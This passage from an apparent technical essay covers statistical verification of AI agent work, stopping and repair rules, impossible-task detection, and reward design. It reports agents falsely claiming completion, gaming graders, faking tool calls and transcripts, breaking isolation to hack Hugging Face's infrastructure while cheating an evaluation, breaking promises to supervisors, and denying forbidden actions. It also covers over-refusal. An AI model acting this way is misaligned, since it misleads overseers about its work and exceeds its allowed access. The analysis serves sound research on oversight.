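where the gate fixes the bet λ before it sees the result. If the skill doesn't help, D is at most zero on average, so the wealth has no tendency to grow. The registry admits the skill when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

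Checking continuously requires only slightly more variants when a skill works. To detect an improvement of 10 percentage points 80% of the time, the betting gate needed 148 variants on average, compared with 137 for the fixed t-test. The increase is larger for useless skills, which took 227 variants instead of 137 because nothing ends their exams quickly. Existing benchmarks provide far fewer variants than this. When Chettupalli and Dingari applied the gate to a benchmark with 18 paired results per skill, and also controlled errors across the whole collection, it admitted an average of 2.4 of 87 skills.

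Even a valid gate fails if the author can try again. A useless skill submitted 20 times passed at least once in 42.4% of simulations. Dividing α among the attempts reduced this to 2.4%. Each attempt gets a smaller portion than the last, and the portions never add up to more than α, however many there are. With α = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.19%, the second 0.72%, the third 0.38%, and so on.

An agent that resubmits revised code is in the same position as a skill author, and the remedy requires few extra acceptances. With the reviewer from the Wald example and a total allowance of 5%, the first version would need three acceptances in a row and the second four. Even the tenth would need only five, because each acceptance multiplies the evidence by 4.5. The agent can therefore submit any number of versions, as long as the harness counts every one.

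Chettupalli and Dingari also ran the gate on Claude Haiku 5.5 and an open model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. It admitted both of the skills they had written to help, as well as three published skills on tasks built to suit them. It also admitted a placebo, a page of general advice on news writing that contained none of the rules the graders checked. This wasn't a false admission, because the placebo did raise the pass rate, perhaps by prompting the models to apply conventions they had already learned. The test can show that a skill helped without identifying the reason.

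### What breaks the guarantees

Every method that combines several checks of the same work assumes that each check can reveal something new. If the reviewer in the Wald example always misses the faults in one fifth of wrong work, the test accepts that fifth as finished every time, and the error is 20% instead of 0.9%. Chettupalli and Dingari give an extreme case for the betting gate, in which a single coin toss decides whether the results in an exam are all wins or all losses. The skill has no effect on average, but a constant bet of λ = 1/2 takes the wealth past 20 after 14 wins, so the gate admits the skill half the time.

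One of Cho and Sun's own examples shows the same weakness. Their rule correctly released nothing on a problem where each of the ten programs passed 97% of the visible tests. Each program multiplied the evidence by about 1.19, bringing it to 5.5 after ten programs, against a threshold of 10. At that rate the evidence would have passed the threshold on the fourteenth program, so the limit of ten programs prevented the error, rather than the e-process. Their theorem requires high scores on hopeless tasks to remain rare whatever the earlier scores were. An agent that keeps submitting much the same wrong program violates this condition, so a harness should not count a nearly identical program as new evidence.

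An agent can also learn what the verifier accepts. Suppose that, after reading the reasons for earlier rejections, it writes wrong code that the reviewer accepts 50% of the time instead of 20%. Wald's test then closes wrong work 24% of the time, although it was set to allow at most 1%. The company should measure the false acceptance rate on work that an agent produced after receiving the same feedback. It can also use tests that the agent could not have prepared for. In the registry experiments, the system recorded the skill, then drew a random number and generated the exam variants from it. A skill that contained answers to 300 public examples gained nothing from them.

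A new model or a different mix of tasks can invalidate an old calibration. In one simulation, Chettupalli and Dingari compared runs with a useless skill against stored runs from before the model improved. The betting gate admitted the skill 66% of the time, because the model's improvement looked like an effect of the skill. When an update during the exam affected only the runs with the skill, the error was 15.5%. An update that affected both sides equally did no harm.

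Small changes matter more in long runs. Cho and Sun prove that if the distribution of p-values shifts by at most ε at each step and no check can multiply the evidence by more than M, the error after T checks is at most

α(1 + Mε)ᵀ

With α = 1%, M = 4.5 and ε = 1%, the bound rises from 1.6% after 10 checks to 9% after 50. A company should therefore recalibrate whenever it changes the agent, the verifier or the type of task, and restart the evidence in long runs.

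Wrong calibration labels do the most damage when they mark convincing failures as successes. If a successful run is labelled as a failure, its high score raises the threshold and makes the rule too cautious. The opposite mistake removes a failure from the calibration data, and it is most likely with failures that fool tests and reviewers. Suppose that 10 of every 100 failed runs are mislabelled as successes and all 10 score above the threshold. The rule closes 5% of the other 90 and all of the mislabelled 10, so the real error is 14.5%, while the calibration data show 5%. Discarding unfavourable results has a similar effect. When the simulated registry dropped 20% of the variants on which the skill had lost, as if the harness had failed, the betting gate's error rose from 2.9% to 9.9%. Someone therefore has to recheck a random sample of the runs labelled as successes, using a different method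 from the one that produced the labels.

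## Deciding when to stop repairing and when to give up

After each check, the harness can send the work back for another repair, submit it as it is, or report failure. A harness that rarely accepts wrong work usually also rejects some correct work. If a reviewer rejects a billing script that the migration agent converted correctly, the agent has to change correct code and may break it.

### When another repair helps

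Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, propose a rule called VRR-Stop for choosing between repairing and handing in. Let a be the probability that a round of repair fixes wrong work, and b the probability that it damages right work. If the work is right with probability q, then after one more repair it is right with probability

q′ = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a

The first term is right work that survives the repair, and the second is wrong work that the repair fixes. The gain is

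q′ − q = (1 − q)a − qb

which is positive only while q is below a/(a + b).

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.75. A repair raises the chance that the work is right from 50% to 60%, or lowers it from 90% to 84%. If the harness repairs every time, whatever the checks show, each round moves that chance 40% of the remaining way to 75%. A chance that starts at 90% falls to 84%, then 80%, then 78%.

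The harness can't observe q, so it estimates it from the verifier's votes. As before, u is the probability that the verifier accepts right work and v the probability that it accepts wrong work. If s of m votes accept,

new odds = old odds × (u/v)ˢ × ((1 − u)/(1 − v))ᵐ⁻ˢ

For the reviewer in the Wald example (u = 0.9, v = 0.2), each acceptance multiplies the odds by 4.5 and each rejection by 0.125. Suppose the work starts with a 60% chance of being right, or odds of 1.5, and the reviewer accepts it in two of four readings. The odds become 1.5 × 4.5² × 0.125² = 0.47, a probability of 32%. This is below 75%, so the harness starts a repair, which raises the probability to 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.68 × 0.3 = 49%. If the reviewer accepts the new version in three of the next four readings, the probability rises to 92% and the harness submits it.

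The verifier's error rates affect q but not the boundary. A better verifier helps the harness determine which side of the boundary the work is on, but doesn't make the repairs safer.

### The stress experiments

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500), short Python programs (MBPP) and tool calls (BFCL). The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3 families, which are several generations old. The verifier, usually the same model as the repairer, voted eight times on each version, and the harness allowed up to five repairs. The researchers estimated u and v from repeated votes, without knowing which answers were right. They estimated a and b from at most 300 labelled pairs, each consisting of an answer before and after a repair.

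The main result comes from a stress test on GSM8K in which the repairer received a copy of the problem with a number or condition changed, while the verifier judged the repairer's answer against the original problem. Repair fixed 32% of wrong answers but made 79% of right ones wrong, so it would raise accuracy only if fewer than 29% of the answers were right beforehand.

| Policy | Right answers (of 500) | Average repairs |
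|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Repair until most votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Repair until at least 85% of votes accept | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| Always repair once | 24.6% | 1 |
| Always repair five times | 11.6% | 5 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |

VRR-Stop beat a fixed five rounds of repair by 60.6 percentage points, but never repairing also beat the five rounds, by 58.4 points. VRR-Stop's advantage over never repairing was only 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 4.8. The 60.6-point gap is therefore mostly due to the damage done by five misinformed repairs.

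When the repairer saw the correct problem, a repair corrected 42% of wrong answers and damaged only 2% of right ones. At those rates, repair raises accuracy until it reaches about 95%. On 200 problems, the model got 74.0% right without repair, 84.5% with VRR-Stop and 87.5% with a fixed five rounds of repair. The fixed rounds solved only six more problems than VRR-Stop, but the result gives no reason to prefer VRR-Stop, the more complicated rule, when repairs are this safe.

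The stress setting exaggerates a fault that real agents can have. If a summary of the conversation drops or garbles a requirement, the agent repairs its work to fit the wrong instructions. This probably affects only some repairs. If one repair in ten behaved as in the stress setting and the rest as in the ordinary one, the boundary would be about 81%. At that boundary, the agent should leave a probably correct migration alone but still give most doubtful work another round of repair.

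Repair was also harmful on MATH-500. It fixed 2% of wrong answers and damaged 62% of right ones, and five rounds cut the share of right answers from 79.8% to 15.0%. Wu and colleagues don't label this a stress setting. If the repairer had the correct problem, small models can do severe damage without sabotage.

Stronger models also tend to edit code that needs no change. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed in the code. The agents changed executable code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases, so an agent's decision to make a repair is weak evidence that the work needs one. These rates don't estimate b, because an unnecessary edit may be harmless.

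### How acceptance can rise while quality falls

An engineer who watches the acceptance rate during repair may see it rise while the work gets worse. If a share Q of the work is right, the share of votes that accept is

A = v + (u − v)Q

If a verifier accepts correct work more often than incorrect work, and both rates stay fixed, the share of work it accepts rises and falls with the share that is correct, apart from chance. Acceptance can therefore rise as quality falls only if those rates change during the repair loop. Suppose the share of correct work falls from 70% to 50%, but repaired work is more convincing, so the verifier goes from accepting 20% of incorrect work to accepting 60%, while still accepting 90% of correct work. Overall acceptance then rises from 69% to 75%.

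Wu and colleagues trace one such case through a GSM8K problem about a charge for every 10 minutes. The first answer, $75, was right but got only four of eight votes. The repairer's copy of the problem gave the interval as 17 minutes, so the repairer produced a neat solution with the answer $40, which got six votes. Across the stress setting, repairs turned a right answer into a wrong one in 55% of the problems, and a majority of votes accepted the wrong answer in 24% of these repairs.

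VRR-Stop can make this mistake too. With the verifier's measured error rates and a starting probability of 70%, four votes out of eight lower the probability that the answer is right to about 27%, just under the 29% boundary, so the harness would repair the answer. The calculation treats the votes as independent, so it overstates the evidence against the answer if one confusing step causes several of the rejections.

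To detect a false rise in acceptance, the engineer needs a check the repairer couldn't have adapted to. If the usual reviewer accepts work more often over three rounds but bills from the hidden months match less often, the harness should return to an earlier version.

### When the harness can't estimate the rule

Llama 3 8B was almost useless as a verifier, accepting 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. The method looks for two groups of answers, one with many acceptances and one with few, but the groups overlapped almost completely. It estimated that the verifier rejected 8% of right answers, when the true figure was 61%. The estimate got worse with more data, falling from 27% with 120 samples to 8% with 300.

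This error changed the harness's decisions. Suppose an answer with an 80% chance of being right gets three votes out of eight. With the true rates, the votes carry almost no information, so the probability stays at 80%. The estimated rates imply that right answers get nearly every vote, so getting only three lowers the probability to about 0.2%, and the harness starts a repair. VRR-Stop ended with 22.3% right answers, compared with 80.3% without any repair.

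A large estimation error doesn't always matter. For Mistral 7B, the estimated false acceptance rate was 66 points too low, but VRR-Stop scored within half a point of the same rule using the true rates. Repair was so harmful for this model that the boundary was 1.5%, and most estimation errors left the probability on the same side of it.

For verifiers like Llama, Wu and colleagues propose a fallback, VRR-Guard. It keeps the best version so far and replaces it only if a new version gets at least five more votes out of eight, so a version with four or more votes is never replaced. In the Llama setting, 79.3% of answers were right with the fallback, almost the same as with no repair. With safe repairs it reached only 81.0%, against 87.5% for five fixed rounds. The researchers chose the margin of five by replaying all seven settings on which they report the fallback, which probably makes its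 results look slightly better than they should.

A developer can check whether a verifier's votes can guide repair by having it judge work already labelled right or wrong. If it accepts right and wrong work about equally often, its votes can't guide repair, and the simplest policy is to hand in the first version or give it to a person. A test suite that always gives the same result on the same work also needs to be checked against labelled work, because rerunning it adds no information.

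a and b also change from round to round. In the ordinary GSM8K setting, repair fixed 41.5% of wrong answers in the first round but only 3.2% in the fifth, presumably because the early rounds fixed the easy errors. If the damage rate stayed at 2%, the boundary would fall from about 95% to 62%. In another experiment, two good rounds of repair raised the share of right answers from 45% to 87%, and then misinformed repairs reduced it to 12% by the sixth round. VRR-Stop ended with 69.3% of answers right because it relied on estimates from the first round, before the repairs became misinformed.

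### What another round costs

The general rule of optimal stopping is to continue while the expected gain exceeds the price. If right work is worth L dollars more than wrong work, and a round of repair and checking costs c, the harness should repair while

L × ((1 − q)a − qb) > c, or q < (a − c/L)/(a + b)

Suppose a correct conversion of the billing scripts saves the company $2,000, a faulty one that goes into use costs it $8,000, and each round costs $100. Then L is $10,000, and the boundary moves only from 75% to 72.5%. For a demonstration program with L = $500, the boundary would fall to 25%. Wu and colleagues include a price in their formula but set it to zero in every experiment.

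This formula compares repairing only with handing in the scripts, and leaves out admitting failure. Handing in the scripts has an expected value of $2,000q − $8,000(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 80%. At q = 78%, a harness that followed the formula would stop repairing and hand in the scripts, at an expected loss of $200. It should instead take more readings or pass the job to an engineer.

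The next table compares the choices for the version with a 32% chance of being right and counts an honest failure as $0. In the third row, the harness submits the repaired version if at least three of four new readings accept it, and otherwise gives up.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Hand in now | −$4,780 |
| Give up now | $0 |
| Repair once and check again | about $720 |

The harness should therefore try again. But if the work is almost certainly wrong, another round is worth $100 only if it has at least a 9% chance of fixing it. A fix rate that drops to 3% by the fifth round, as in the GSM8K experiment, would be a good reason to give up.

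More rounds also help little when the agent's work already passes its own test. *PatchBench* (2026) tested agents on repairing security flaws. A larger budget raised the share of flaws solved by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 from 56.8% to only 58.2%. Many failed patches stopped the crash that the agents were trying to fix but left related attacks open or broke normal use. Because these patches already passed the crash test, further rounds against it would have given the agents nothing to correct.

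These calculations cover only the next round, so they can stop an agent just before a large improvement. In one of Anthropic's web design experiments, the ninth version of a museum site was polished but conventional. In the tenth round, the agent discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery, which the engineer called a creative leap. In other runs, the engineer preferred a middle version to the last one. A harness that saves every version can let the agent explore more, because it can undo a bad round.

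### Context anxiety

An agent may also stop for reasons unrelated to the state of the work. When Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noticed that "context anxiety" made the model wrap up early. As fischerafael reports in *The model that learned to worry*, the model consistently underestimated how much space it had left. It was applying a rule such as "stop when the context is nearly full" to a wrong estimate, and the rule would have been bad even with an accurate one.

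Anthropic started fresh agents because summarizing the earlier conversation wasn't enough to prevent this. The resets added delay and complexity and used more tokens, and Anthropic wrote that they became "dead weight" with Claude Opus 4.5.

Written instructions become outdated in the same way. An older Anthropic guide included a sample prompt telling the model never to stop a task early, however little context remained. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic advises developers to avoid showing the model its remaining token count. A December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still lists "finishing long tasks" as a point to watch with Claude Fable 5.2, and early stopping in long agent prompts with Claude Haiku 5.5. Early stopping has therefore continued after context anxiety ended, though its causes may now be different.

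An instruction that corrects early stopping in one model can also make a later model continue for too long. The same guide warns that Claude Opus 4.6 explores more than its predecessors, so developers should tone down instructions that pushed earlier models to be thorough. An instruction never to stop early might keep such a model working on a task it can't do.

After changing the model, developers should therefore measure a and b again and look for parts of the harness that they can remove. Anthropic's engineer first cut the harness back radically, but performance fell and the engineer couldn't tell which parts had mattered. Removing one component at a time worked better.

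### Tasks that can't be done

An agent that recognizes an impossible task early avoids spending further rounds on it. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 impossible tasks from ordinary ones. They had three models solve each original task, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. Human reviewers checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible with the remaining tools.

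Nine models then had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Continuing used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved the most ordinary tasks but wrongly continued on 54.6% of the impossible ones, so an agent's success on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to whether it will recognize an impossible one.

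Having one model plan and another carry out the plan reduced the rate at which agents continued when they should have stopped to as little as 2.6%. The planner has to list the capabilities a task needs before anyone uses a tool, which may reveal that one is missing. But a planner that always stopped would score 0%, so a developer should also measure how often the two models refuse tasks they could do.

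*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other has a single change, such as a missing detail or contradictory evidence, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses would get no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out, but only 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask.

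In 17.8% of the runs on tasks that agents should decline, the agent stopped without explaining why, which did not count as declining. Stopping this way does no direct harm but leaves the user without a reason or a question to answer. In another 2.6%, the agent took the forbidden action and then claimed that it hadn't. Some agents canceled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An agent should therefore check every later step it can before taking one that it can't undo.

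Agents can also give up too readily. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug and then either fix it or make no change made it more willing to stop, but no better at recognizing when it should. With this instruction, it correctly left finished code alone in 88.5% of cases, compared with 60.5% when it saw only the bug report and 47.5% when it was told just to reproduce the bug first. But it also left the code alone in 93.6% of cases where an earlier fix was faulty and the code still needed work, up from 77.3%.

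### Who may declare a task impossible

The agent should be able to propose that a task is impossible, because it is usually the first to encounter the obstacle. Another party should confirm this, since an agent that can close tasks as impossible by itself can avoid any hard task. A fixed program can confirm some obstacles, for example by comparing the tools a task requires with those available. A second model can look for a way around the obstacle, and Claude Code's evaluator can already return a verdict of "impossible". The person who set the task should make the final decision, because many tasks are impossible only under their current constraints, and only that person can grant access or relax a requirement.

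Repeated failure is much weaker evidence that a task is impossible than a demonstrated obstacle is. Suppose 5% of a company's tasks are impossible, and each attempt at the others has an independent 30% chance of success. After ten failures, the probability that the task is impossible is 65%. If the chance of success on possible tasks is only 2% per attempt, that probability is 6%. The agent may well be right to give up in both cases, but in the second it should report that it couldn't do the task, because a stronger agent or a person might succeed.

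### Runs that reach the limit

If a run reaches its limit before anyone has accepted the work, the harness should record it as unfinished. Reaching the limit means only that the budget ran out, not that the work is right or the task is impossible. VRR-Stop, as Wu and colleagues tested it, submits the current version once the repairs run out, however unlikely that version is to be right. A company that recorded these versions as done would count its most doubtful work as complete.

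The harness needs to detect limits at every level. When a single response from Claude reaches its output cap, the software returns the stop reason "max_tokens". A harness that checks only whether the model requested a tool could mistake the cut-off text for a final answer. When a limit ends the run, the harness should save the latest and best versions, their check results, and which limit was reached. It can still run the verifier afterward, and the closing authority may accept the work on the basis of a passing result.

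Accurate records of these runs also improve later stopping rules. If a task is still open after five repairs, the company knows only that it needed more than five or that no number would have been enough. The company will overestimate *a* if it counts such runs as successes, and it will also do so if it leaves them out, because the hardest tasks are the ones that reach the limit.

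## Rewarding an agent that chooses when to stop

The rules for repairing work and giving up assume that whoever applies them wants the work to be right. But developers may train an agent by rewarding it whenever a grader accepts its work, and a company that sells an agent's services may charge for each task recorded as done. In both cases, whoever chooses when to stop also gains from a recorded success, and so has a reason to stop when the work looks best.

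### Rewards that give useless work no profit

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study this problem using the example of a drug company and a regulator. The company pays an entry cost C, then gathers trial data for as long as it likes. It may know that its drug is useless, but the regulator doesn't. Before the trial, the regulator announces how the company's reward Rₜ, such as access to a larger market, will depend on the data up to time t.

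Suppose the company receives the reward only when it stops. The regulator wants a company with a useless drug to make no profit on average, whatever its stopping strategy. This means that if the drug is useless,

E[R_τ] ≤ C, or E[R_τ / C] ≤ 1, for every stopping time τ

The second form is the definition of an e-process, so the contract deters useless drugs exactly when the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. This rules out some natural rewards. Suppose the entry cost is 1 and the reward is 15 for one approval from a reviewer that accepts wrong work 5% of the time. If the reviewer reads the work once, an agent that submits wrong work earns 0.75 on average, which is less than the entry cost. With up to ten independent readings, the agent has a 40% chance of approval and earns about 6 on average.

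Payments during the trial need a stricter rule, because evidence can fall again after the regulator has paid for it. Chugg and colleagues propose milestones. The regulator pays rⱼ the first time the e-process reaches the level aⱼ, and chooses the payments so that

r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … ≤ C

If entry costs 1, the regulator could pay 5 at level 10 and another 25 at level 50. By Ville's inequality, a useless drug has at most a 1/10 chance of reaching level 10 and at most a 1/50 chance of reaching level 50, so each payment costs the regulator at most 0.5 on average. Together they use up the whole allowance (5/10 + 25/50 = 1). A company whose effective drug reaches both levels receives 30. With the reviewer from the Wald example, two acceptances in a row would earn the first payment and a third would earn the second.

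Increasing the reward by 1 each time the evidence reaches a new whole number would break the rule almost at once. The increases at levels 2, 3 and 4 alone use up 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, which is already more than 1.

The guarantee covers the average profit, so a useless drug can still earn a reward by luck. It also does not determine how much evidence a company with an effective drug will supply. Chugg and colleagues derive a nearly optimal stopping point for a company that values the logarithm of its reward and discounts later rewards. With an entry cost of 1 and normally distributed results with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, their formula has the company stop when its reward reaches about 15 if each round of delay reduces the value by 10%, and about 91 if each round reduces it by 5%. The reward here equals the evidence, so the regulator gets far less evidence from a company that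 discounts delay more heavily.

### Who should control the stop

Economists have asked who should decide when to stop gathering evidence if it is expensive. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an informer who pays for research and gains from approval whether or not the product is good. An evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see every result as it arrives, and the informer can give up at any time.

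Approving the billing scripts gains the company $2,000 if they are right and loses it $8,000 if they are wrong, so it breaks even when the chance that they are right is 80%. If the informer can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops researching and submits the work as soon as the probability reaches 80%, because more evidence could only lower its chance of approval. If research is free and half of 100 such jobs are right, the informer gets all 50 right ones approved, along with 12.5 wrong ones on average. The company gains $100,000 from the right jobs and loses $100,000 on the wrong ones, so the research is worth nothing to it.

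An evaluator that can always ask for more evidence will demand more than 80%, since it doesn't pay for the research. But the informer then gives up sooner when the early results are bad, because it would have to pay for more research and be less likely to succeed. The evaluator does better by committing in advance to a somewhat lower standard, which keeps the informer working longer.

| Who controls the stop | Evidence needed for approval | How soon the informer gives up |
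|---|---|---|
| The informer, with one final request | just enough for the evaluator to break even | latest |
| The evaluator, free to ask for more | most | soonest |
| The evaluator, bound by a standard set in advance | between the two | between the two |

Both parties prefer that the evaluator commit in advance to a level of evidence rather than stay free to keep asking for more. The commitment must be binding, because once the evidence reaches the agreed level, the evaluator would rather wait for further evidence. Completion criteria that the engineer fixes on Friday can serve as this commitment, provided the engineer doesn't add another check whenever the agent passes the last one.

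If research and delay cost nothing, the commitment eliminates both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. If research is expensive enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that giving the informer control produces the larger total benefit, because strict standards make the informer abandon too many good products. Their total includes the informer's own gain from approval. That makes sense for a drug company, but a training reward is only a number, and the company approving the agent's work has no reason to count it as a benefit. If the reward is left out, the company gains nothing on average when the informer controls approval of work the company wouldn't have approved without evidence, and somebody still has to pay for the research. The economic case for letting the informer decide therefore doesn't apply to a model that closes its own tasks.

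The model also assumes that the informer can't hide bad results. Henry and Ottaviani note that the outcome would be the same if the informer saw the results privately and could prove them, as long as the evaluator knew how long the research had lasted. An agent that reports one passing check and leaves out nine failures violates this condition.

### Rewards in training

A training reward can have the same form as the payment at the end of a drug trial. The model works on a task, decides when to submit, and receives, say, 1 if the grader accepts the work and 0 if it doesn't. But unlike a drug company, a model in training doesn't pay to enter and can't decline to take part. Training makes behavior more common when it scores better than the alternatives, so whether it discourages false claims of completion depends on how much reward the agent could have earned by being honest about the same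 unfinished work.

Suppose an accepted claim of completion earns 1, a rejected claim earns 0, and an honest report of unfinished work earns h. An agent that claims completion gives up h, so h acts as the entry cost. A false claim earns no more on average than an honest report if the chance that the grader accepts it is at most h. If h is 0, any chance of false acceptance makes a false claim the better choice. If the grader accepts unfinished work 5% of the time, h = 0.05 is enough for one check, but h must be about 0.4 if the agent gets ten independent checks and needs to pass only one.

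A reward that large for honest failure reduces the incentive to finish, because success now earns only 0.6 more. If training also subtracts 0.1 for the extra work, the agent gains by continuing only when its chance of finishing is above 17%, compared with 10% when honest failure earns nothing. Alternatively, the developer could subtract 0.05 from the reward for each submission. If the checks are independent, submitting unfinished work would then not raise the agent's average reward, however many times it tried.

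A fee doesn't help if the grader always accepts a particular kind of unfinished work. An agent that produces this kind earns 0.95 every time, so training will tend to reinforce the behavior. If 1% of the agent's attempts on hard tasks have this fault at first, and each stage of training doubles the odds, 91% will have it after ten stages. The agent also often writes the report that the grader reads, whereas the drug company can't choose how patients respond to its drug. Chugg and colleagues' guarantee requires evidence that stays weak on unfinished work however the agent behaves. If a good summary can persuade the grader, the grader's approval isn't that kind of evidence.

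### Evidence that training favors apparent success

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that seem to aim at looking successful, which he calls "apparent-success-seeking". Claude Opus 4.5 regularly left out parts of large, loosely specified tasks and then claimed to have finished. The missing parts were typically hard to do and hard for a program to check. When Greenblatt asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. He mainly blames reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. On work that is hard to check, skipping a difficult part may score better than visibly failing at it.

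The essay also reports that AI reviewers' ratings of long runs sometimes had little to do with real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. Training on such ratings would favor the runs that cheated.

Greenblatt's account rests mostly on personal experience with two models, on tasks harder than most people give them, and Greenblatt often couldn't tell poor motivation from poor ability. Some of the early stopping may instead come from a training penalty for long runs or for exceeding the context limit, since Opus 4.5 often finished just before its context window filled up. In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar ones to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge.

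METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Smyth and colleagues suggest why difficulty would matter. An agent can earn the reward for an easy task with little effort by doing the work, but as tasks get harder, the work takes more effort while claiming to have done it does not.

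The developers now track this behavior. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's reports on its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims" and that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding work. These reports confirm the problem exists in current models, but counting false claims isn't enough to identify their cause.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to identifying the cause. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented memos, articles and similar documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty.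 The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task.

A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents that said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after reading documents that said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the late version's behavior depended much more on what the documents said the grader rewarded. Before reading any documents, the late version had broken the promise close to 87% of the time.

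The late version might simply have learned more from the documents. To check this, Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, had comparatively little effect on the results. A general improvement in learning from documents should have affected both. However, the growth was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

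This is good evidence that the model became more sensitive to its grader over the training run, but weaker evidence about false completions today, because o3 is several generations old, these versions had no safety training, and breaking a promise to finish a task is different from claiming to have finished it. The experiment also didn't test whether grading errors were responsible by repeating the training with a better grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, had an internal representation of the grader. When Anthropic suppressed the representation's effect, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

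### Rival explanations and remedies

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for overclaiming: specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. In specification gaming, the grader sometimes accepts a convincing report of work that the agent hasn't done, and training reinforces such reports. In goal misgeneralization, the grader may never have made a mistake. If the training tasks were so easy that the agent always did what it reported, then "do the work" and "report the work as done" always earned the same reward. A model that learned the goal of reporting the work as done would behave well until it met a task too long or tedious to finish. Better graders would reduce specification gaming, but they wouldn't reduce goal misgeneralization unless training also included tasks on which agents are tempted to report work they haven't done.

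A third possibility is that training often gives one reward for a whole run. If the result is good enough, that reward also reinforces any false statement in the final report. A developer could score the report separately against the log, so that a false claim about the work would lower the report's score even when the work is good.

OpenAI supports the first explanation for o3. Smyth and colleagues report that the company attributed the model's false claims about its own actions to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, an application of the reward h, and reported that this reduced the false claims. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews.

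That figure doesn't prove that the remedy failed, because nobody tested the same models without it. The tasks were also different, and a model may learn to admit that a tool is missing without learning to admit that it has read only 150 of 221 files. To test directly whether training causes overclaiming, researchers would have to train several copies of a model on the same tasks with different graders, some of which check the report against the log, and then compare the copies' claims on long tasks that none of them had seen.

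An agent also has a reason to tamper with its log if the grader reads it. In 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to run in isolation hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to falsify them. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agent must therefore have no access to the software that writes the log.

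### Payment per resolved conversation

Companies that sell agents can face a similar incentive. Intercom charges businesses $0.99 when Fin, its customer-service agent, resolves a conversation. Intercom's *Fin pricing* defines two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer writes something like "That helped" after Fin's last answer. In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help, and 24 hours of silence after an answer is enough to qualify.

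| What the customer does | What the business pays |
|---|---|
| confirms that the answer helped | $0.99 |
| says nothing for 24 hours after an answer | $0.99 |
| leaves in frustration, and Fin doesn't detect it | $0.99 |
| says nothing after a clarifying question | nothing |
| asks for a person | nothing |
| returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom removes the charge |

The customer decides whether the problem is solved only if they reply. If they don't, Intercom counts the problem as solved and charges for it whenever Fin's last message was an answer. Stripe is a business partner of Intercom, yet its *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* wrongly says that Intercom charges "only when a customer confirms" that the answer worked. On Intercom's forum, bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, objected to the rule and said that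 steering customers into confirming was error-prone.

Chugg and colleagues' condition can be used as a rough test of the $0.99 price. If an answer costs Intercom 10 cents to produce, a useless one is profitable on average when more than about 10% of the customers it fails to help leave without replying. The share is probably higher, since many people who get a useless answer from a chatbot will try something else. The rule also favors answering over asking, because when a request is vague and the customer is about to leave, a guess earns $0.99 and a clarifying question earns nothing.

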